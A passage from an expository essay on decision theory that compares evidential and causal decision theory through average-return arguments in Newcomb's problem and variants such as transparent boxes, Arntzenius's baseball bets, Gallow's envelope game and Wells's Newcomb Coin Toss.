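The difference a − b measures how well the predictor distinguishes one-boxers from two-boxers. Its accuracy is a for one-boxers and 1 − b for two-boxers, so the mean of the two is (1 + a − b)/2, which is 50% when a equals b.

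If a test gives both groups the same share of full boxes, a equals b and two-boxers must win by $1,000, whatever that share is. Newcomb's problem could be run this way, like a drug trial. After the predictor has filled the boxes, an experimenter would toss a coin for each person and tell them how many boxes to take. Random assignment is good practice in medicine because it breaks the link between treatment and subgroup, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that no reversal can occur without such a link. In Newcomb's problem it also prevents the predictor from being accurate, because the predictor cannot foresee the coin toss.

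An evidentialist will object that a trial that controls for the prediction removes the link between choice and prediction that made the problem interesting. A causal theorist can object that a test with a working predictor gives most of the full boxes to one group. Both results follow from the design. Greene describes the difference as one of experimental control. To find out what an act causes, the experimenter controls for everything the act doesn't causally affect, including the prediction. The prediction is left uncontrolled when the experimenter wants the average return that evidentialists care about.

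### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, people who make a choice that both standard theories reject do better on the overall average. Suppose the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. It puts the million in if it expects her to take one box and leaves the box empty otherwise. This forecast is well defined even for agents whose choice depends on what they see. With 90% accuracy, the four possible policies do as follows.

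| Policy | With a full box | With an empty box | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 90% of the time, $1,000,000 | 10% of the time, $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Always one box | 90% of the time, $1,000,000 | 10% of the time, $0 | $900,000 |
| Always both boxes | 10% of the time, $1,001,000 | 90% of the time, $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 10% of the time, $1,001,000 | 90% of the time, $0 | $100,100 |

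Agents who would take one box if they saw the million, and both if they didn't, earn $799,100 more on average than agents who always take both. But among agents who see the same contents, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more than those who take one.

EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees. Once she can see whether the million is there, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so even EDT gives her no reason to leave the thousand. Followers of both theories therefore average $101,000. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) describes a version with $10 and $1 in the boxes. Arntzenius calls the people who leave the dollar "insane". He notes that everyone can foresee that these people will end up richest, but thinks this hardly makes them more rational than anyone else.

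Some decision theorists do think that people who take one box even after seeing the million are more rational. Schwarz notes that functional decision theory, a newer theory, recommends this choice. Its supporters can welcome the $900,100 average. An evidentialist can't, because the kind of average she cites against causal theorists also counts against her.

Erica is the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue. In an earlier transparent game, she and the two-boxer Chloe both saw an empty box, while a third contestant, Fred, saw a million and left the thousand behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did. She says it is unfair to compare them because they were making different choices. In her view, two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred had different evidence. Her rule selects which instances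 to compare, and it separates people who see a full box from people who see an empty one.

Whoever compiles the averages must also choose whether to sort agents by what they did or by what they would have done. Out of 100 agents with the first policy in the table, ten see an empty box and take both. Sorting by what agents did puts those ten among the two-boxers. If the other 100 agents always take both boxes, there are then 90 one-boxers averaging $1,000,000 and 110 two-boxers averaging about $91,900, though the sorting doesn't change anyone's payoff.

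### Replayed and fresh instances

There are two ways to work out how well agents would have done with a different choice. One is to replay recorded instances, keeping the contents of each box as they were and changing only what the agent takes. The other is to run each policy afresh, so that the predictor examines agents who have that policy and fills their boxes accordingly.

For the opaque-box problem with 90% accuracy, the possible averages are:

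| | Boxes the predictor prepared for one-boxers | Boxes the predictor prepared for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

In fresh runs, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing averages $101,000. When the one-boxers' instances are replayed, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. When the two-boxers' instances are replayed, the averages are $100,000 and $101,000. These population averages are the same four sums given earlier as what a single agent might expect, depending on how sure she was of her own choice.

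In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe proposes the replay as the fair comparison. She writes the average from an option A, in the series of instances that someone who chooses B should expect, as

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · u(A, K).

CER(A | B), the "Chloe-expected return", is the average payoff of choosing A, weighted by the probabilities that apply when someone chooses B. Erica compares CER(one box | one box) with CER(both | both). Chloe compares CER(one box | both) with CER(both | both), which shows how a one-boxer would have done with the boxes that two-boxers get.

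A one-boxer can object that the replayed instances hardly belong to Newcomb's problem, because if the 100 one-boxers took both boxes in a replay, the predictor would have been right about only ten of them. The causal theorist replies that the choice could always affect whether the forecast came true, so a replay that holds the contents fixed should let the accuracy change. Both descriptions of the replay are correct, so the replay can't settle the disagreement about whether to keep the contents or the accuracy fixed.

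Replaying has a further difficulty in problems where neither option dominates. Gallow's contestants also play a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor with 80% reliability leaves $100 behind whichever door it expects them not to choose. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, and replaying the same instances with white would give $80. The same is true with the colors swapped, so replaying favors whichever door the person didn't choose. The result therefore depends on which instances one starts from, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing wins every replay.

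Chloe then suggests starting from the instances of someone who is equally likely to choose either door. The money is behind each door half the time, so every way of choosing averages $50 if the choice is unconnected with the money's location. Erica objects that if the predictor can foresee each particular choice, this contestant makes $20. The $50 is the average for a game in which the predictor has stopped working, so it overstates what a real contestant would make.

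### Arntzenius's baseball bets

The transparent version counts against both EDT and CDT. Arntzenius also wanted a case in which average return favours CDT over EDT. Such a case would be a parity counterexample, a problem in which the same kind of argument favours the opposite theory.

In Arntzenius's example, Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of them, and Mary knows this. For each game she has to take one of two bets:

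| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose it.

Mary follows EDT. If she hears that she will lose, she bets on the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 on them and $2 on the Yankees. If she hears that she will win, she again bets on the Red Sox, because she would win $2 on them and $1 on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in every game and averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1, a loss of 70 cents.

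Arntzenius's causal theorist treats the result of the game as the state and remains 90% confident in the Yankees after the announcement. The causal expected value is 70 cents for betting on the Yankees and minus 70 cents for betting on the Red Sox. She bets on the Yankees every time and does gain an average of 70 cents a game, which is $1.40 more than Mary averages.

Sorting 100 games for each bettor by what she heard beforehand gives a different picture.

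| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 games, +$1 each | 10 games, −$2 each | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 games, +$2 each | 90 games, −$1 each | −$0.70 |

This is another Simpson reversal, with the parties' positions switched. Mary does $1 better than the Yankees bettor whether the news is good or bad, but she hears bad news in 90 games out of 100.

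A causal theorist who accepts this overall average after rejecting the one in Newcomb's problem may seem to be picking whichever suits her. Arntzenius's discussion of which states to use gives her a better defence. He shows that if the states are uncorrelated with what people choose, and an agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies, choosing by causal expected value also gives the highest average return. The result of the game is uncorrelated with people's choices, because the Yankees win 90% of the games whichever team people back. The contents of the opaque box are correlated with people's choices, and so are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" in the baseball example. Arntzenius doesn't make the lack of correlation a general requirement of rationality, since he holds that one should two-box in Newcomb's problem, where the right states are correlated with the choice.

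Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that the causal theorist has no beliefs about which bet she will make, and her 70 cents depends on this assumption. Wells analyzes the case without it. Let p be her probability that the Yankees win. Betting on the Yankees is worth 3p − 2 dollars to her and betting on the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3p, so she prefers the Yankees only if p is above two-thirds. If she hears that she will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox, so p equals her probability of betting on the Red Sox. If she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, p is low, and by CDT she should bet on the Red Sox instead.

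Wells then lets the bettor pay a small fee before the season to silence the predictor. An evidentialist who can foresee her own choices pays, because otherwise she expects to lose 70 cents a game. A causal theorist with the same foresight also pays, because she can't count on herself to bet on the Yankees after bad news. Both then back the Yankees and do equally well. This seriously weakens the example as a parity counterexample, because the gap between the theories exists only for a causal theorist who does not know how she chooses.

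### Ahmed and Price's reply

Ahmed and Price make two objections to the example. One is that it is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that a later act affects an earlier event. That is relevant because if Mary hears that she will lose and can still bet either way, then whichever team she backs will lose, and it will look to her as if her bet decides the game. But Arntzenius's example requires the games to be independent of her bets, so that the Yankees still win 90% of them.

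The other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. An evidentialist should compare only instances in which agents have the same information, but the average of minus 70 cents mixes instances in which Mary has heard good news with instances in which she has heard bad. Ahmed, Wells, and Hare and Hedden all make this objection. Wells explains that EDT recommends backing the Red Sox only after the announcement, when Mary expects that bet to do better, and not before it, when she expects the bet to do worse. She therefore never follows EDT's advice while expecting another bet to pay more.

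Although Wells defends CDT, he accepts this reply. It protects EDT's advice for each bet, but Mary still faces the 70-cent loss and can foresee it before the season starts. An evidentialist is willing to pay not to hear the announcement because she takes that earlier point of view. Ahmed and Price's rule excludes that point of view from the assessment of each bet, since Mary has already heard the announcement by then.

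### Grouping by knowledge or by control

The two parties now have different rules for deciding which instances to compare. Evidentialists group instances by what the agent knows when she chooses. Causal theorists group them by the facts her choice cannot affect. The rules give these results, with the third column of the baseball example again relying on Arntzenius's assumption:

| | All instances together | Same knowledge | Same facts beyond the agent's influence |
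|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Transparent boxes | One box on seeing the million | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Baseball bets | Yankees | Red Sox | Yankees |

Grouping by knowledge agrees with EDT in every case, and grouping by what the choice cannot affect agrees with CDT. Averaging over everyone disagrees with each theory in some cases. An evidentialist who starts only from the fact that one-boxers are richer therefore has to add the rule of grouping by knowledge to keep EDT's other verdicts. Schwarz thinks that both grouping rules beg the question, as does whatever rule supporters of functional decision theory use.

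The rules can still have consequences that their supporters would rather avoid. The evidential rule makes the comparison depend on whether the agent has looked. In a variant that Wells discusses, she may look into the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or two. An evidentialist knows that she will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees. With 90% accuracy, she would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking, which is the difference between the average returns from one-boxing and two-boxing when the box is opaque. Many people will find it strange to pay so much not to learn something that was settled yesterday. The evidentialist can reply that looking would make her take both boxes, and that people who do so usually find the opaque box empty.

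It is also hard to say what "the same knowledge" covers. Weatherson notes that a follower of CDT facing Newcomb's problem thinks her opaque box is empty, while a follower of EDT thinks hers is full, because each knows how she will choose. By Erica's standard of the same evidence and probabilities, the two are not making the same choice, so the original comparison between them fails. Erica could instead require only that they agree on how likely a full box is given each option, which they do. But EDT uses those same probabilities, so this standard would count two choices as the same when they don't differ in any way relevant to EDT.

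An everyday example raises another problem for the evidential rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache, but that the association vanishes among people who drank the same amount. Suppose someone can't tell how drunk he is. Grouping by knowledge puts him with everyone else who can't tell, and if those who undress wake up with fewer headaches, the rule favours undressing, even though undressing won't prevent a headache. An evidentialist can answer, as in Nozick's case of the would-be academic, that the man probably has other evidence of how drunk he is. That seems right about most real drinkers, but the rule still gives bad advice to someone without such evidence.

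The causal rule has most trouble with a perfect predictor. By the time Mary bets, she can affect neither the result of the game nor the announcement she has heard. If the rule holds both fixed, it leaves no instances with different bets to compare. When the Yankees win, for example, everyone who heard "you will lose" bet on the Red Sox, and everyone who heard "you will win" bet on the Yankees. To compare the bets, the causal theorist has to imagine instances in which the perfect predictor is wrong, or else ignore the announcement, even though Mary can no more affect it than she can affect the game.

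In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT but that examples devised by Ahmed support EDT, so neither theory gets every case right. He judges an option by how probable a good outcome is in possible situations where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. This resembles the causal rule of selection. But if Mary's announcement and the result of the game are both held fixed, only one of her bets is compatible with a predictor that never errs. A rule of this kind therefore needs a separate provision for cases where the fixed facts already determine the choice.

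## Correcting the average for unequal opportunities

A causal theorist who says that two-boxers were offered less should be able to describe a comparison with equal offers. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, tries to do this. Denying that rational choice has any connection with getting what one wants seems drastic to her, so she looks for a long-run test that corrects for what each player was offered. She goes through four versions before settling on one.

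Chloe starts from the causal formula. Over many games, it gives an option's average return if each state occurs as often as the agent's present probability for it, so that everyone faces the same mixture of states. Erica, the one-boxer, points out that this probability depends on how likely the agent is to choose each option. Chloe therefore has to pick one mixture, and she picks the one an agent should expect given the option the agent actually chooses. The result is the Chloe-expected return, CER(A | B), which is the average return from option A in the games that someone who chooses B should expect.

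### Replays and mixed strategies

Chloe first proposes that choosing A is irrational if the alternative, B, would have earned more in the same long run, that is, if CER(B | A) > CER(A | A). By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing is not.

The proposal fails in the door game, where the 80% accurate predictor leaves the $100 behind the door it expects the contestant not to choose. Replaying the games always favours the other door, so the proposal makes both of the available choices irrational. Gallow notes that William Harper accepted this kind of result in 1986. Chloe is reluctant to, because she thinks a contestant can surely make some rational choice. Erica avoids the problem because both doors average $20, so she is happy with either.

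Chloe remembers that when she leaned towards black, white looked better, and the other way round. She stopped wavering when she was equally likely to choose either. So she now judges mixed strategies, which select each option with a certain probability, instead of single choices. Her second proposal is that a strategy is irrational if another strategy would have a higher average in the first strategy's long run. She expects every strategy to average $50 in the 50/50 strategy's long run, so the 50/50 strategy should pass.

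Erica's objection that the 50/50 contestant would really make $20 means that every strategy fails the proposed test. Over 100 of that contestant's games, the money is behind the black door 50 times, so always choosing black in those games would average $50, more than the 50/50 strategy's $20. The 50/50 strategy therefore fails, as the others already had.

The trouble comes from the arithmetic of prediction. If a contestant chooses black with probability b, the money is behind the black door with probability

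0.2b + 0.8(1 − b).

This equals one half only when b is one half. Anyone who plays the 50/50 contestant's games with a different strategy must therefore be less predictable than she is. If someone always chose black in those games, for example, the predictions would be right only half the time. Erica thinks the attempt to equalise opportunities is confused because it compares a predictable player with an unpredictable one.

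Chloe's third proposal removes that difference by treating both players as unpredictable. She keeps the proportion of games in which each state occurs, but ignores any connection between the state and the option chosen in a particular game. For a strategy T tried out in the long run of a strategy S, the "unpredictable expected return" is

UER(T | S) = Σ P(K | S) · Σ P(A | T) · u(A, K),

where the first sum runs over states and the second over options. A strategy is now irrational if another has a higher unpredictable return in its long run. The 50/50 strategy passes in the door game, since all strategies tie at $50.

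With two options, a strategy is acceptable under this proposal exactly when it is an equilibrium in the version of CDT developed by Brian Skyrms, which Arntzenius and James Joyce also endorse. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce defends such a version against Andy Egan's problems, in which agents must choose something they know they will regret. He argues that Egan misapplies CDT by making agents commit before they have processed all their information about what their acts would cause.

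### The envelope game

Gallow tests the third proposal on a game resembling Egan's problems. The contestant takes one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take Y, and nothing if it expected her to take X. The predictor is 90% accurate about each choice.

If she takes X with probability x, the $100 is there with probability 0.1x + 0.9(1 − x), or 0.9 − 0.8x. The causal expected value of X is then 90 − 80x dollars, while Y is always worth $20. The two are equal when x is 7/8, so the equilibrium strategy takes X seven times out of eight. Over 800 games, a contestant with this strategy can expect the following:

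| | X holds $100 | X is empty | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes X, 700 games | 70 games | 630 games | $7,000 |
| Takes Y, 100 games | 90 games | 10 games | $2,000 |

She wins $9,000, an average of $11.25 a game. Someone who takes Y every time averages $20.

The unpredictable return of her strategy is also $20. X contains $100 in 160 of the 800 games. If her choices had no connection with the predictions, she would take X in 140 of those 160 games and win $16,000 across all 800 games, an average of $20. But the predictor foresees her choices, so she finds the $100 only 70 times.

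Erica asks what Chloe could say to someone who always took Y and won nearly twice as much. Chloe first answers that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run, but she has to withdraw this because taking Y in all 800 games would have won $16,000 from the same envelopes. The opportunity defence therefore doesn't help her here.

Some defenders of equilibrium do not require the agent to randomise. Once both envelopes look equally good to her, she may pick either one. She may then take Y, but she may also take X on the ground that it is worth $20, even though people who take X average $10. An agent who knows how accurate the predictor is can work out the $10 average before she picks. Chloe accepts that getting rich in a long run where nobody can predict her is little guide to how she should choose when somebody can.

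### Wealth held and wealth created

Chloe gives up looking for one long run in which to compare everybody. In her fourth proposal, each player keeps her own long run, but what counts is how much her choices added to the wealth she found there. If the alternative to A is B, the amount that choosing A wastes is

CER(B | A) − CER(A | A).

A negative result means that the choice created wealth. The rational option is the one that wastes less or, what comes to the same thing, creates more. The figures for the three games are:

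| Choice | Average winnings | Average from the alternative in the same games | Created or wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 wasted |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 created |
| Black door | $20 | $80 | $60 wasted |
| White door | $20 | $80 | $60 wasted |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 wasted |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 wasted |

By Chloe's standard, two-boxing is rational. Either door is permissible, because a contestant can't avoid wasting $60 on average and Chloe doesn't fault anyone for waste that nobody could avoid. In the envelope game, the only permissible choice is X.

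Erica asks why Chloe doesn't measure how much each person's fortune grew. By that measure, a one-boxer who finds the million has earned $1,000,000. Chloe answers with a variant in which the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the contestant's bank account the day before. The contestant can't check the account and chooses only whether to take the remaining $1,000. Erica agrees that this is the same game in every relevant respect and that she would still leave the $1,000. But her fortune would no longer change when she chose, while Chloe's would grow by $1,000. A before-and-after measure therefore depends on when the money arrives. Comparing what a person has with what she would have had from the other option gives the same result in both versions.

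This is a good reason for a causal theorist to prefer Chloe's measure. An evidentialist can reject both measures and use people's final wealth instead, which the date of the deposit doesn't affect either.

### The objection to taking X

Erica finds the verdict on the envelopes silly. She takes Y and has $20, while Chloe takes X and averages $10.

Chloe replies that people who take X were offered less. In their games, X is worth $10 on average and Y is worth $20, so the most they could average by always taking the same envelope is $20. In the games of people who take Y, X is worth $90 on average. Those people get $20 and miss out on $70, while she misses out on only $10. She therefore accepts that a predictor can make people rich for choosing irrationally and leave those who choose rationally poor, and she thinks this happens both here and in Newcomb's problem.

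The envelope game is worse for her than Newcomb's problem, though. A two-boxer can say that she earned the most she could from the boxes in front of her, but someone who takes X earns less than the people who took Y and less than she would have earned by taking Y in her own games. Her choice therefore loses on both the evidentialist's comparison and the causal theorist's replay. The only point in its favour is that people who take Y fall even further short of what they could have had, and it isn't obvious why that should give her a reason to accept a smaller sum.

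Erica's last argument is that, in Newcomb's problem, she gave up the thousands to have a long run full of millions. Chloe replies that one round's choice doesn't affect the next round's prediction, so the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first round. In that case, Erica was already going to get the millions, and leaving the thousands did nothing to cause that. Erica agrees, but she wants credit for the millions anyway, because she thinks it is enough that leaving the thousands is evidence of them. Their exchange ends with the same disagreement about making a difference that Bales described.

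So the only link Chloe keeps between rationality and riches is that rational choices create more wealth. Her proposal defines the rational option as the one that creates more, so this link can't also be independent evidence for the proposal. Wells made the same complaint about one-boxers who argue from expected return.

### A long run that nobody faces

Chloe thinks she has stopped relying on a single shared long run, but with two options her rule gives the same ranking as one. Choosing A wastes less than choosing B exactly when

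CER(A | A) + CER(A | B) > CER(B | A) + CER(B | B).

Dividing both sides by two turns this into a comparison of average returns over a mix of games, half prepared for people who choose A and half for people who choose B. In the envelope game, always taking X in such a mix averages ($10 + $90)/2, or $50, while always taking Y averages $20. The rule's choice therefore makes people richer over a long run of such games. But a player who always makes that choice should not expect to face this mix, in which the predictor would be right about her only half the time. This objection is close to Erica's complaint about the third proposal.

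Weatherson, who later sets the rule against EDT in a signalling game, puts it in a simpler form. For two options and a near-perfect predictor, add up what each option would pay under the two possible predictions and choose the larger total. X would pay $0 or $100 and Y would pay $20 either way, so X wins by $100 to $40. The same sums settle the matter for any predictor that is equally accurate about both choices, however good it is:

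| Accuracy | X averages | Y averages | X wastes | Y wastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 | $20 | −$30 | $30 |
| 80% | $20 | $20 | $0 | $60 |
| 90% | $10 | $20 | $10 | $70 |
| 100% | $0 | $20 | $20 | $80 |

The difference in waste is always $60. With an infallible predictor, anyone who follows the rule always gets an empty envelope, knows that she will, and could have had $20. Taking X is reasonable when the predictor is guessing, and many people would take it at 60% or 70% accuracy. It is much harder to defend at 100%, and a rule that gives the same verdict across that whole range seems to leave out something relevant.

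### The rule outside the dialogue

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow defends the rule for two options. He objects to ordinary CDT mainly because its advice changes once an agent starts to follow it, even though she could have foreseen the change. Suppose a fairy godmother has left a cake in Aleppo or Damascus, wherever she predicted the agent would go. She is right about 60% of the people who go to Aleppo and 90% of those who go to Damascus. Ordinary CDT tells an agent who is more than 80% sure that she will go to Aleppo to go there, then recommends Damascus if she changes her mind. Gallow's rule always recommends Damascus, because a person who goes there has a 90% chance of cake and would have had a 10% chance in Aleppo, while a person who goes to Aleppo has a 60% chance and would have had a 40% chance in Damascus. People who follow the rule also do better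 on average in this case.

Others have arrived at the same rule. David James Barnett calls it graded ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by causal standards once the agent supposes she has chosen it. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, reached the rule by considering two boxes and a nearly perfect predictor that puts $100 in the one it expects him to take. Box A carries a $10 fee, and he starts out 75% confident that he will choose it. Ordinary CDT tells him to pay the fee, since A is worth about $65 after the fee and B about $25. Pruss thinks it is pointless to pay when he is nearly certain of a prize either way. By his rule, choosing A gains him about $90 and choosing B about $110, counting the fee saved, so he takes B. He later noticed that Barnett had already published the proposal, and he remained dissatisfied with it, partly because he could not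 see how to extend it beyond two options.

Extending the rule to more than two options is difficult because the amount a choice creates or wastes depends on which alternative it is compared with. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, and an 80% accurate predictor whose errors are split evenly. If it predicts P, it puts $50 in R. If it predicts R, it puts $100 in Q, and if it predicts Q, it puts $150 in P. Someone who takes P gets $15 on average, which is $5 more than she would have got by taking Q but $25 less than by taking R. Applied to two boxes at a time, the rule prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Barnett accepts such circular preferences. Gallow considers them irrational and drops the weakest preference in the circle, which here is the one for R over P. The agent then takes P, the choice with the highest average return. However, the procedure for removing circles comes from a voting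 method and doesn't follow from the idea of measuring how much wealth a choice creates.

Spencer's (2023) *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* objects that graded ratifiability sometimes forbids an agent to take the option she knows is best. Suppose an infallible predictor put $1 in envelope a if it expected Amelia to take a, and $2 in envelope b if it expected her to take b. The rule requires her to take b, because she gets $2 if she takes b and only $1 if she takes a. But if Amelia knows that she will take a, she also knows that b is empty and that a is the better option.

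Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, accepts this consequence and argues that ordinary CDT has it too. Suppose the prizes are $1 in c and $100 in d, and Casey knows, with 99% confidence, that he will take c. By the causal formula, c is worth 99 cents to him and d is worth $1, so CDT tells him to take d. Spencer would deny that Casey can know c is better while his expectation for d is higher. Gallow replies that knowledge is compatible with a small chance of error, which is why it can be sensible to buy insurance one knows one won't need. His reply means the objection is no reason to prefer ordinary CDT, but the advice to Amelia is still odd. An evidentialist would give her the same advice, since people who take b average $2 and people who take a average $1.

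### When everyone is offered the same sum

A causal theorist may also link rational choice to making more money, but only in problems where everyone is offered the same amount. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells attribute one-boxers' wealth to "unequal environmental fortune", since one-boxers' rooms usually hold far more money than two-boxers' rooms. They then describe a problem in which the rooms hold the same amount of money.

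An agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets what is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and left the other empty. It is 90% accurate about people who press with the right hand and no better than chance about people who press with the left. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus. Right-handers therefore average $15 and left-handers $50, though $105 is available to every agent. Spencer and Wells conclude that left-handers are richer because they choose more rationally, even though pressing either button with the right hand always pays $5 more than pressing it with the left.

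A strict causal theorist can answer that agents offered the same sum may still have unequal opportunities. The money is in the black box nine times out of ten for someone who always presses white with her right hand, but only half the time for someone who always presses it with her left. With the contents held fixed, pressing with the right hand still pays $5 more. Spencer and Wells put more weight on the point that an agent who tries to maximise causal expected value here can't do so knowingly. Once she is confident which button she will press with her right hand, she should expect the money to be in the other box. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, can knowingly maximise causal expected value.

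Their comparison of rooms doesn't settle what to do in the envelope game. The two envelopes together hold $120 when the predictor expects Y and only $20 when it expects X, so the people who take Y were again offered more.

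## A fair-coin problem in which evidential choosers end up poorer

In the envelope game, as in Newcomb's problem, people who chose differently were offered different sums, because a predictor had set the amounts. Wells looked for a problem in which a predictor still makes EDT and CDT disagree but doesn't affect the money in the box. If followers of one theory ended up poorer in such a problem, they couldn't reply that the predictor had offered them less.

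### Paying not to look

Wells starts with Viewcomb, the variant described earlier in which an agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A "reflective" follower of EDT, who knows that she will still be following EDT when she chooses, would pay up to $799,000 not to look when the predictor is 90% accurate. A follower of CDT looks, since she will take both boxes anyway.

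Paying to stay ignorant sounds foolish, but it doesn't leave evidentialists poorer than causal theorists. With a fee of $1,000, the averages are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | Pays the fee | One box | $899,000 |
| Follower of CDT | Looks | Both boxes | $101,000 |
| Follower of the "insane theory" | Looks | One box | $900,000 |

A causal theorist therefore can't use Viewcomb to turn the average-return argument against EDT. The people who end up richer than the evidentialist follow Wells's insane theory, which tells them to look and then take one box even if they see it is empty. Wells doesn't think their wealth vindicates them, because the predictor keeps giving them chances at the million.

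But the evidentialists in Viewcomb get those chances just as often, and trail the insane theorists only by the fee. If equal opportunities were enough for a fair comparison between two groups, this one would favor the insane theorists. In a footnote on this difficulty, Wells is inclined to say that average wealth is no evidence of rationality when some decision in the problem is at a disadvantage, as two-boxing is here. Without a restriction like this, his own argument would support people who leave a visible $1,000 behind.

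EDT still faces a separate objection. Wells cites a 1967 theorem of I. J. Good's, which he glosses as the claim that it is always rational to gather more evidence before deciding if doing so costs almost nothing. EDT violates this claim in Viewcomb. But in the baseball example, a causal theorist who could foresee her own choices also paid to silence the predictor, so EDT isn't the only theory that can lead someone to pay to avoid information. Wells later raised a related worry in *Evidence and Rationalization*. Suppose someone ought to study for a test but doesn't want to, so she looks for something she can do that would make it true that she ought not to study. Wells suggests that nobody can do this, and argues that under EDT it is possible and sometimes even advisable.

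Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they don't think a case like Viewcomb is the best evidence against it. In their version, the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. Paying at least achieves something by her own standards, because it stops her from later making a choice she now expects to be worse. Isaacs and Levinstein instead look for a case in which no later decision depends on the information.

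In their example, John's captors toss a fair coin and will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% probability if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light in any later round red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

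If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, there are two possible sequences. If the first light was red, the second gives him no further evidence, and the probability of torture is 90%. If a green light came before a red one, the two cancel out, and the probability is 50%. So if he pays, and isn't sure that this is the first round, his confidence that he will be tortured is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it, although the dollar has no effect on the coin.

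Whether paying looks worthwhile depends on what the average includes. Suppose 200 people pay and 200 don't, and the coin lands tails for half of each group.

| | Red lights seen by people who will be tortured | Red lights seen by people who will go free | Share seen by people who will be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people who don't pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 200 people who pay | 189 | 29 | 87% |

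People who pay appear to be tortured slightly less often if each red light counts as an instance. But paying adds nine red lights on each side without saving anyone. If each person counts once, the captors torture 100 people in each group, and those who pay also lose money. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument depends on what John should believe when he doesn't know which round he is in, which is disputed. On one view, EDT gives him no reason to pay.

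### The coin and the light

Wells's own counterexample keeps the choice between paying and learning, but a coin toss determines what is in the box. He first describes a version without a predictor, called Coin Toss. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads and a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who buy it lose $2,000. Wells thinks an average-return argument works here, because buyers get the check as often as anyone else and are poorer only because they spend $3,000 for no reason.

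Newcomb Coin Toss adds a predictor and a light. After the distributor has filled the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it. The contents and the forecast together determine the light:

| Contents | Forecast | Light | Result if taken for free | Result if bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Takes it for free | On | +$6,000 | +$3,000 |
| Check | Buys it | On or off, by a second coin toss | +$6,000 | +$3,000 |
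| Invoice | Takes it for free | On or off, by a second coin toss | −$4,000 | −$7,000 |
| Invoice | Buys it | Off | −$4,000 | −$7,000 |

The agent first decides whether to look at the light, which costs nothing, or to pay $2,000 to go ahead without seeing it. She then decides whether to buy the box or take it for free.

Under CDT, if x is her probability that the box contains the check, taking the box for free is worth 10,000x − 4,000 dollars and buying it is worth 10,000x − 7,000. Taking it for free is worth $3,000 more, whatever the light has shown her. A follower of CDT knows this beforehand, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

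EDT tells an agent who has seen the light to buy the box, whether the light is on or off. Suppose the predictor never errs and the light is on. If she buys, the predictor must have expected it, and an invoice with that forecast would have turned the light off. The box must therefore contain the check, and she will gain $3,000. If she takes it for free, the predictor must have expected that instead. Two-thirds of the boxes with that forecast and a lit light contain the check, so she should expect

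⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it must contain the invoice, since a check with that forecast would have turned the light on. She will lose $4,000. If she buys it, there is a one-third chance of the check, and she should expect

⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000 ≈ −$3,667.

Buying is therefore better by about $333 in both cases.

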